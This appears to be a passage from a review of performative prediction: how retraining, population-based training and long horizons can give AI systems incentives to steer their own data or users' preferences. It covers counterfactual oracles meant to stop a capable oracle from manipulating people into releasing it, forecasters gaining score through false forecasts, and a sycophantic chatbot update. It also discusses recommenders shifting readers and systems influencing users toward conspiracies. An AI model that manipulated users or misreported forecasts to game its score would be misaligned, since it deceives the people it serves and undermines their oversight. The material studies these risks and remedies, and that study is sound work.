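All three conditions are necessary. Perdomo and colleagues give a case where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. If the first forecast is 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining changes it back, and the cycle repeats forever with every forecast as wrong as possible. No finite ε exists here because a slight change in the forecast around one half flips the outcome. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even if the model barely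 affects the data. An example is the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. If θ is positive, the outcomes are positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. If θ is negative, the loss is lowest at θ = 1. The stable point is 0, but retraining from any other point alternates between −1 and 1 for any positive ε.

A further theorem limits the gap between stable and optimal models. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the data, then

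$$\|\theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

When people barely react to a model, steering them gains little, and the two kinds of solution are nearly the same. Squared error meets this condition only if the outcomes stay within some range.

These theorems don't directly cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work that relaxes the theorems' assumptions. Li and Wai dropped convexity and showed convergence to models where the slope of the loss is nearly zero on the data they produce, though such a model may not be the best one for that data. Mofakhami and co-authors instead assumed, more realistically, that people react to a model's outputs rather than its exact parameters. The loss then has to be convex only in the predictions, and squared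 error meets this condition for any network.

The original framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. That is doubtful for a recommender, since a reader's interests after a year depend on everything the feed has shown them. Brown and co-authors let the next data distribution depend on both the previous distribution and the model, and retraining still converges if this combined dependence is weak enough.

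The experimental work is far less developed than the proofs. Measuring a distribution map requires deploying many different models and recording how people respond to each, which is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has done it. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people react. In simple cases, a designer can work out β and γ from the loss function, but usually has no measured value of ε to compare them with.

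### Where the pressure to steer comes from

We can find the source of the pressure by splitting the slope of the performative risk in two. In the form that Kehrenberg and colleagues give, with $p_\theta(z)$ for the probability density of the data under D(θ), it is

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)\; +\; \ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\,\big]$$

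The first term is the ordinary supervised gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the predictions changed and the data didn't. The second term accounts for the shift in the data that the model causes, and favours parameters that make low-loss data more common. This second term has the same form as the policy-gradient update, with the loss in place of the return and the data in place of the actions.

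In the asset example, the first term is θ − 2 and the second is 0.5 − 0.5θ. At the stable point, θ = 2, the first term is zero but the second is −0.5, so raising the forecast would still reduce the deployed loss. At θ = 3 the terms are 1 and −1, and they cancel. Plain retraining stops at 2 because it uses only the first term. The same is true of a variant that uses less compute, taking one gradient step on the current data before each redeployment.

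The pressure to steer therefore comes from crediting the model with the shift in the data, and a model can shift the data a great deal without receiving that credit. This often remains true under repeated retraining. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) distinguishes updating a model's parameters, which doesn't change the data distribution, from deploying the updated model, which does. A system can be updated and deployed thousands of times, with each update fitted to data that the previous deployment influenced, without the second term ever entering the calculation.

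Some methods deliberately include the second term. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe several that aim for the optimal point, since deployers usually want the lowest possible loss. One of these, performative gradient descent, fits a model of how the data respond and then follows both terms. Others try different deployments and compare the losses. A reviewer can look for either approach, or for a step that selects models by their performance after deployment, which also credits a model for its effect on the data but does so without an explicit formula.

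Minimising deployed loss can leave people worse off. In one of the survey's running examples, a school district predicts which students will graduate and gives extra support to those it expects to drop out. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of graduating without support and a 90% chance with it, and the model must predict one outcome. If it predicts that the student will graduate, the student gets no support and the prediction is wrong 60% of the time. If it predicts that they will drop out, they get support and the prediction is wrong 90% of the time. Minimising the deployed error rate therefore means predicting that the student will graduate and withholding the support. Plain retraining would instead keep switching between the two predictions.

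### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

A *self-fulfilling* prediction helps to bring about what it predicts, and a *self-defeating* one helps to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, illustrates both with hospital models. A model that predicts death may lead doctors to switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, after which the patient dies. A model that predicts readmission may trigger a follow-up visit that keeps the patient out of hospital.

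Retraining can make either of these worse without any pressure to steer. The deaths that follow from withdrawn treatment make the mortality model's predictions look correct, so its measured accuracy is misleadingly high and the next model rates similar patients as even more likely to die. In the readmission case, the follow-up visits make high-risk patients look safe, so the next model may rate such patients as low-risk, and they may lose the visits that kept them well. The first loop can stabilize, but that only means that the predictions match the deaths they help to cause.

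There can also be several stable points. If depositors withdraw whenever a published forecast says that a bank will probably fail, a forecast of safety and a forecast of collapse may both be accurate. Fybish and Susnjak note that retraining can end at different stable points depending on where it starts, and that some stable points are far from optimal or even have the highest performative risk. Unlike plain retraining, a method that minimises deployed loss compares these points, and it would select the collapse if collapses were easier to predict.

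According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economists Grunberg and Modigliani showed in the 1950s that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, provided that the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. The forecast that flips between 0 and 1 has no correct value because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses one half.

People sometimes want a forecast to turn out wrong, though. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks intends to use the answer to prevent them.

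### Training only on answers nobody read

One remedy is to score predictions only when they had no chance to influence anything. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is extremely capable and that some answer would persuade people to release it.

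In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event E, the *erasure*, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever follows. If F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and $I_E$ is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

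$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

S is a *proper scoring rule*, such as negative squared error, meaning that the expected score is highest when o is the true expected value of F. Nobody reads o during an erasure, so o can't affect F, just as predictions can't change the 2019 loan records. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram that contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The answer affects the first copy and the score comes from the second, so no path leads from the answer through the real world to the score.

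Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people did see it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 on its own made 7.8 if a prediction of 6 was published. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased before anyone saw it, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error on published predictions did not, because it had learned to predict the profits companies would make if nobody saw the prediction. Retraining on published predictions would have moved the prediction for the example company from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually toward 10.5, which is accurate once published but 75% higher than the profit the company would have made on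 its own.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can stay constant under retraining for a different reason. Each round estimates the same quantity, which deploying the forecast does not affect. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that predicting the outcome as if the system were not deployed can be performatively stable without minimising performative risk.

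The design has several ways to fail:

- The erasure has to be complete. If the answer leaks, or if the automatic scorer can be manipulated, the answer can influence its own score again.
- Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle's best answer would then take into account what people do on reading the second one's answer, and manipulation could come back in that way.
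- The question must have an answer that someone can check even when nobody read the prediction. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, doctors go ahead and test the treatment.
- The oracle must aim only at its score on the current question. A participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* thinks this may be hard to ensure. An oracle that also valued later rewards could use the answers people do read to influence them.

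Hiding answers also has drawbacks. The system learns only from the erased episodes, so it learns slowly when erasures are rare, and a warning that is erased can't help anyone. Hospitals face a similar problem when they consider a hold-out group, patients for whom they ignore the model's recommendation in order to collect undisturbed data. Fybish and Susnjak list this among the field's ethical difficulties, because those patients may miss a treatment that would have helped. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by simulating them in the model that the system plans with. The answers are then only as good as that model's predictions of what would happen without them.

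Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*. People always read its answers, but it must choose them from a short list of answers that are probably safe. This limits what the oracle can do but doesn't remove the incentive. They consider it worst suited to questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, because the oracle would then be deciding the outcome more than predicting it.

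### Forecasting the outcome of each possible response

The other remedy is to forecast the outcome under each response people might make. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which no single forecast is correct. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of a wave of infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. A forecast of 90% is therefore wrong because it leads to distancing, which prevents the wave. A forecast of 10% is wrong because it leads to no distancing, so the wave comes. Even a forecast of 50% is wrong, because it doesn't trigger distancing and the wave is then certain.

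A *conditional forecast* gives a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The policymakers pick the option with fewer predicted infections, and both numbers are correct. The forecast still influences what the policymakers do, but it no longer influences the relationship it describes between distancing and infections.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it is conditional on. If frightened citizens also read the forecast and stay at home whatever the government decides, it affects infections through a second path, which conditioning on distancing alone doesn't account for. The forecaster would have to condition on the citizens' behaviour too. Boeken and colleagues prove that whenever the causal diagram leaves such a path open, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram has no correct conditional forecast. They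 concede that the assumption that no such path exists may be hard to justify in practice.

Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not earn the best score. Suppose traffic on Route A is hard to predict. A forecaster can predict a terrible jam there, so that everyone takes the more predictable Route B and nobody finds out that the forecast for Route A was false. Boeken and colleagues give a numerical example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm. One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and a decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. The forecaster's score is the negative squared error. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected score of −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the second. This halves the decision-maker's chance of success but improves the forecaster's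 expected score to about −0.19, because the outcome of the second action is easier to predict.

Here, as in the asset example, a false forecast scores better because it makes the outcome less uncertain. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even when every action always has some chance of being taken. Rewarding the forecaster for how well the decision turns out can work if the decision-maker reliably follows the forecast, but it gives the forecaster an explicit stake in the outcome.

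Their other solution is to subtract the unavoidable uncertainty from the score, leaving only the gap between the forecast and the true distribution. For the asset, that means counting the squared bias and ignoring the variance, which moves the best forecast from 3 back to 2. The true distribution is unknown, so the scorer must estimate the gap from repeated outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, their estimator needs at least two observations of each action under the same forecast.

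With that measure, if the forecast affects outcomes only through the action, one round of retraining gives a forecast that is correct, stable and optimal. This assumes that the model can represent the truth and that every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecast is. Plain retraining does not reward falsely predicting a jam on Route A, but it also needs the second assumption. If an early model wrongly predicts a jam there and every driver avoids the route, no new data about it will arrive, and later models can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

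## Model selection and tuning can reveal incentives that training hid

Plain retraining gives a model no credit for shifting its own data. However, developers usually train several versions and keep the best, and comparing those versions after deployment can give a model that credit. Training and selection then form two nested loops. The *inner loop* adjusts the parameters of one model, and the *outer loop* uses the results to decide which models or settings to keep.

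Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding an outer loop changes what a system learns when the performance measure stays the same. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, had presented an earlier version of the idea. The full paper uses a simulated news recommender and two much simpler environments, which it calls unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. The unit tests are deliberately simple so that a learner will pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

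### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments is population-based training, or PBT. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that designers normally choose before training. It trains a population of learners in parallel and repeats four steps:

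1. Each learner trains in the ordinary way, with its own hyperparameters, for a number of steps called the interval, T.
2. The procedure scores every learner on the metric the designers care about. This can differ from the loss that the inner loop minimises.
3. It overwrites weak learners with copies of strong ones. In the version that Krueger and colleagues use, the bottom 20% receive the parameters and hyperparameters of the top 20%.
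4. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random, and training resumes.

A search that passes on only hyperparameters can affect behaviour indirectly, for instance by finding a better learning rate. PBT also copies the parameters, so it can directly spread whatever behaviour scored well, and it does this many times in one training run.

Each learner has its own copy of the environment. The inner loop treats the current reader as fixed, as plain retraining does. But the outer loop compares errors on readers whom each recommender's earlier choices helped to attract or drive away. In this respect, it resembles a search for a performatively optimal model.

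### A prediction that makes the next one easier

The supervised unit test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current step is therefore zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other has no variance at the next step, so predicting zero for it will be exactly right.

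Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always predicting zero gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises the expected error on that number from 1 to about 1.25 but cuts the error on the other from 1 to 0, so the total falls to about 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy because each update depends only on the current error, which always falls in expectation as the prediction moves closer to zero.

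Krueger and colleagues trained predictors with and without population-based training (PBT), which tuned the learning rate and scored each learner by its loss on the last step of the interval. The predictors passed the test without PBT, but with PBT and a large population they often failed, giving up accuracy on one number to make the other easier to predict.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

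In the reinforcement-learning test, the learner cooperates or defects at each step. Its reward depends on that choice and on its previous one, which it can't observe.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, while constant defection earns −1/2. Cooperation would be the better policy if the discount factor γ were above 0.5, but the experiment sets γ = 0, so the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failing the test because it means that training favoured an action for its effect on the next step.

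The learner's policy has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which passes the test when used alone. For any fixed value of the parameter, the current action is independent of the last one. The extra point for having cooperated last time therefore raises the average reward of both actions equally, and the update still favours defection.

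With PBT added, many learners cooperated, but only when populations were large and intervals were short. A larger population is more likely to include an unusual learner that cooperates a lot and scores well, and PBT then copies that learner. Shorter intervals mean more rounds of selection and leave the inner loop less time to push the copies back towards defection.

PBT produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when it compares learners on a single reward and its horizon is no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and its previous action. A learner that usually cooperates probably cooperated at the last step too, so it tends to earn 0, while one that usually defects tends to earn −1/2.

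A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting has an advantage over cooperators for only one step. In the paper's example, five learners all cooperate at first, with no inner training and selection after every step. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over a second learner. At the next step, the second learner earns 1/2 because it had previously cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both earn −1/2 because both defected on the previous step. The remaining cooperators earn 0, so PBT starts copying cooperators over defectors.

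To isolate the effect of a longer horizon, a control experiment replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. For example, over the ten steps after a cooperative move, constant defection earns 1/2 once and −1/2 nine times, a total of −4, while constant cooperation earns 0. A longer horizon can therefore reveal the incentive without PBT.

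### Q-learning without an outer loop

Correlation can also produce cooperation without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues gave the same game to a Q-learner with γ = 0 that explored 10% of the time. Since this learner can't observe its previous action, it keeps only two estimates, the average reward it has received for each action.

If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner would defect. Suppose instead that each action has a probability q of repeating the one before. The averages are then

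$$Q(\text{defect}) = -\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12 - q \qquad\qquad Q(\text{cooperate}) = -(1-q) = q - 1$$

Cooperating has the higher average whenever q is above 3/4. With q = 0.9, the averages are −0.4 for defecting and −0.1 for cooperating.

The correlation arises because the learner's policy changes over time. It mostly cooperates in some periods and mostly defects in others, so each action usually follows the same action. The averages therefore mainly compare cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, with defection after defection, which earns −1/2, and a difference caused by the previous action appears to come from the current one.

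In three of the five runs the paper presents first, the Q-learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 did so, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. In these cases, the learner's estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. An average of −0.07 means that 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection, while 43% of defections followed a cooperative move. Over a long run the learner switches in each direction equally often, so it would cooperate about 86% of the time, which fits the observed rate.

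These learners never settle on cooperating or defecting. During a cooperative period, exploratory defections earn 1/2, so the estimate for defecting rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating. The learner then defects repeatedly and earns −1/2, which soon lowers the estimate for defecting again. Q-learning with uncorrected decoupled approval kept returning to tampering through a similar cycle.

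In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learning when rewards depend on the policy as well as the action, as when other drivers cut off a self-driving car because they know such cars are timid. Bell and colleagues consider learners that pick actions by estimated value. They prove that if exploration fades out and the estimates become accurate, such a learner can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, under which every action it takes is the best one given that policy. In this game, constant defection is ratifiable but constant cooperation isn't, because a reliable cooperator would earn more by defecting. They also show that some learners never converge, so the theorem doesn't rule out long periods of cooperation. Nor does the theorem cover the Q-learners here, which keep exploring at a fixed rate.

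The Q-learning failure depended on an artificial start. The experimenters set the initial state to cooperation and gave the learner one made-up experience of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The failure shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but the rate of 10 in 30 does not estimate how often Q-learning would fail elsewhere.

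### The simulated news recommender

The recommender simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step it picks a reader at random, favoring the more loyal types. A small neural network chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article according to their interests. The network learns to predict these clicks by ordinary supervised training. After each step, that type of reader becomes more interested in the type of article at the top, and its loyalty changes according to how interested it was in that article.

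Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 matching trials without it. Each trial had 20 recommenders, which began with identical readerships. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones. It didn't alter any hyperparameters, so this copying was the only difference between the two sets of trials.

With PBT, accuracy improved faster, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers shifted faster. Interests also changed more overall. The readership typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

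A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it is better at choosing articles they like, so the paper also compares recommenders at the same accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more shift only above it. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

The simulation has built-in rules for how articles change readers, so it can't show how much real recommenders change their readers. The results were similar across a range of settings, as long as the readership began with a nearly even mix and loyalty changed faster than interests.

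Farquhar and colleagues later reused the simulation to test an objective that ignores clicks gained by changing readers' interests but still rewards building loyalty through good service. Interests drifted less under this objective than the ordinary one. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, which makes it a useful baseline.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which keeps the outer loop. N learners train in N copies of the environment, and after each step every learner moves to the next copy in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. The benefit of a learner's cooperation therefore goes to whichever learner arrives next. Since PBT ranks learners against each other, helping a rival makes the cooperator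 less likely to survive.

In both unit tests, context swapping brought behaviour close to what the inner loop alone produced. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures. After a swap, a learner enters an environment where another learner took the last action, which breaks the correlation between the learner's own past and present actions.

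In the recommender simulation, swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shifts under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the readerships start out the same but diverge, so a recommender that moves to a new readership may need to recommend different articles. Swapping also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A company could try rotating its models among groups of real users, but those groups would differ, and people in different groups talk to each other.

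### Outer loops in current practice

The experiments used only toy environments, so applying their results to deployed products takes some inference. The results suggest that for an outer loop to reveal a hidden incentive, each candidate's score must depend on something its own earlier outputs could change, and selection must pass on whatever produced the behaviour.

Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest error on a fixed set of examples. This doesn't meet the first condition, because the model's outputs can't change those examples. Neither does a hyperparameter search that uses a fixed set. Either practice can meet the condition if the scores come from live users, as in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results.

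Meta's chat models are a close parallel. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its reinforcement-learning stage takes a fixed conversation and rewards only the next reply. The team then tests new models on live users for seven days, measuring how regularly people engage and, among those who engage, how much. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the existing model, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. The team also switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm after an A/B test in which it increased regular engagement by 1.52%.

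A reward for the next reply gives a model no credit for making someone more attached to a character later in the week, but a seven-day engagement test does. Combining the two looks like putting a short-horizon inner loop inside a longer outer loop, though this comparison is an inference. As with Pinterest's rise in retention, the engagement figures don't show whether they reflect better replies or changes in the users.

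Meta's outer loop probably exerts much weaker selection than PBT. It compares a few candidates over a week, whereas PBT needed large populations and frequent selection to fail the unit tests. Each version also starts from the same Llama 3.1 model, so a successful version passes on its training methods and its conversations with users, but not its parameters. Live tests can catch problems that the inner loop misses. In version 12, a reward model trained on user conversations rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but engagement was 2.9% lower than with the previous version. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model.

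An A/B test can also favour behaviour that the developer doesn't want. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI created many candidate updates to GPT-4o in April 2025 and tested a handful on users. Users preferred one version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released that version but withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company launched it because of the positive signals from users, even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

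The same account suggests that the sycophancy came from changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test therefore seems to have favoured a behaviour that the inner loop was already rewarding. It is an example of an outer loop selecting an unwanted behaviour, but not clear evidence that the outer loop revealed an incentive that training had hidden.

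Repeated deployment can create an outer loop that nobody designed. People tend to share a model's successful answers online, and developers may later train new models on them. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that training only on outputs that pass such a filter is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest. In the paper's experiments, a program replaced users and kept only correct solutions to planning puzzles. After five generations, a small language model solved about three to five times as many puzzles as at the start.

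This implicit reward applies to each output separately. It can favour an answer that flatters the person deciding whether to share it, but it doesn't reward the answer for making that person easier to please later. Competition between models could add that reward. If several models supply text for the same future dataset, one that has made its users easier to please may contribute more of the examples. Its behaviour would then spread much as a winner's parameters spread under PBT.

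## How far ahead to optimise when people's preferences can change

Selecting models by user engagement over a week indirectly lengthens the optimisation horizon. Designers also set the horizon directly, through the discount factor or the length of training episodes. When a system can change people's preferences, the horizon helps determine whether doing so earns enough later reward to make up for any reward lost at first.

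Carroll and colleagues (2024) analyse this choice with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which the system's action $a_t$ can change along with the state of the outside world $s_t$:

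$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. $R_\theta$ is defined practically, as whatever the best available technique would learn by asking the person, in that state, to evaluate what the system might do. It therefore includes the person's biases in that state.

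The model does not specify which of these reward functions should count. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best under all of them, and the designer then has to choose.

### The conspiracy example

At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. He scores the two actions as follows:

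| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he comes to believe them. Influenced Bob always wants to see them. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system adds up the score he gives at each step. He scores the first conspiracy −100 and each later one 100, so showing him conspiracies at all H steps gives a total of 100(H − 2), while doing nothing gives 10H.

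| Horizon | Do nothing | Show conspiracies, scored by Bob at each step | Show conspiracies, scored by Bob as he was at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | −400 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | −500 |

Influencing Bob becomes optimal at a horizon of three steps. Mixing the two actions does no better. If the system instead discounts rewards over an unlimited future, influencing him is optimal when the discount factor γ is above 0.55.

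A stronger objection from Bob only lengthens the horizon needed for influence to raise the total score. With a penalty of 1,000 points for the first conspiracy, that horizon would be 13. Natural Bob's penalty could instead grow with the horizon, since he has more to lose, but Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute.

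The same numbers also fit a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while she is tired, but wants them once she has more energy. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the states, actions and scores can do both, because these are identical in the two cases.

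### Scoring by current or initial preferences

The last two columns of the horizon table correspond to two objectives, *real-time reward* on the left and *initial reward* on the right:

$$U_{RT}=\sum_{k=1}^{H}R_{\theta_k}(x_k) \qquad\qquad U_{IR}=\sum_{k=1}^{H}R_{\theta_1}(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is what happens at step k and $\theta_k$ is the person's cognitive state at that step, so $\theta_1$ is the initial one.

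A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks is close to the first, because each click comes from the reader as they are at that moment. A system is close to the second if its developers learn a model of someone's preferences once and then optimise for that model over many steps.

Real-time reward can favour influence that the person rejects in every state. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence. After being influenced, they give 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. They prefer inaction by 5 points either way, but they score both options higher after being influenced. Over two steps, inaction earns 10 points, while influencing the person once and then stopping earns 25.

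Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later changes his mind by chance, it will influence him to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, since Bob, once influenced, will say he wants more of the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related concern about personalised assistants that optimise for the preferences they have inferred so far.

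Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that maximises reward as the initial Derek scores it encourages him to write and keeps him writing, even though the later Derek scores every further step at −10. Freezing the reward function removes the direct gain from changing Derek's preferences, but they still change when he becomes a poet, which the frozen function rewards.

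Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one they propose allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Under this rule, a system could encourage Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, towards either career, because all three versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule permits only inaction for Bob and Diana.

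### Why long horizons reward influence

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through, compared with a policy of inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition is broader than that of a control incentive in a causal diagram because it includes influence that is a side effect of the optimal policy.

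The theorem about long horizons covers a finite, deterministic problem with two cognitive states, in which the system can move the person from the first to the second but never back. Suppose that, for some ε > 0, the system can earn an average of over ε more reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then real-time reward creates an incentive to change the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

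In the proof, getting to the point of influence and making the change causes a fixed, one-off loss of reward, C. The total gain from the change then grows by about ε per step, so it eventually exceeds C however small ε is. If a change loses 1,000 points and then gains half a point per step, it makes up the loss after about 2,000 steps.

The condition on rewards is weak, since the changed person only has to be slightly easier to satisfy in the long run. The other assumptions are more restrictive, and Bob's case doesn't meet them because he reverts as soon as the system does nothing. Influencing him still increases reward, though. The theorem is about optimal policies, so it shows that an incentive to influence people exists. Whether a trained policy acts on that incentive depends on whether training finds the influencing behaviour and credits it for rewards that may arrive thousands of steps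 later.

A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible during training. If every episode ends after five conversations, a system can't practise a change that takes twenty.

### What a shorter horizon leaves in place

Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to influence people in ways that take a long time or are rewarded late. It also leaves out later harms, such as the trust that a recommender loses by showing clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also reward the recommender for encouraging addictive use. *Position* (2026) describes the short-horizon problem in chatbots, where ratings of single responses favour agreement and reassurance over the user's longer-term interests.

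Some influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. Suppose a system must commit at the start to either influence or inaction. Inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, as its effect wears off. At a horizon of 5, influence has earned 4 points and inaction 5. At 6, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead until 15, where the totals are 19 and 15. At 16, it falls behind by 15 to 16. A designer who tested only horizons of 3 and 20 would conclude that influence is never optimal.

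A system that looks myopic may also have a long horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Suppose the operator of such a system repeats these steps:

1. For every candidate video, the model predicts the total watch time that would follow, and the system shows the video with the highest prediction.
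2. The operator records what happens, including the effects of the system's later recommendations.
3. The operator retrains the model on these records, and the system chooses videos using the new predictions.

The predicted total is a Q-value. The recommender estimates Q-values under its current policy and then switches to the actions with the highest estimates, which is a standard reinforcement-learning method called policy iteration. If the estimates are accurate enough, the recommender converges to the policy that maximises watch time over the whole session, even though no step in the procedure plans more than one recommendation ahead.

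Plain retraining on immediate outcomes doesn't have this effect. The argument applies only approximately to real recommenders, since their estimates are imperfect, their users change for other reasons, and they often filter and reorder videos to add variety. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much these complications weaken the pressure.
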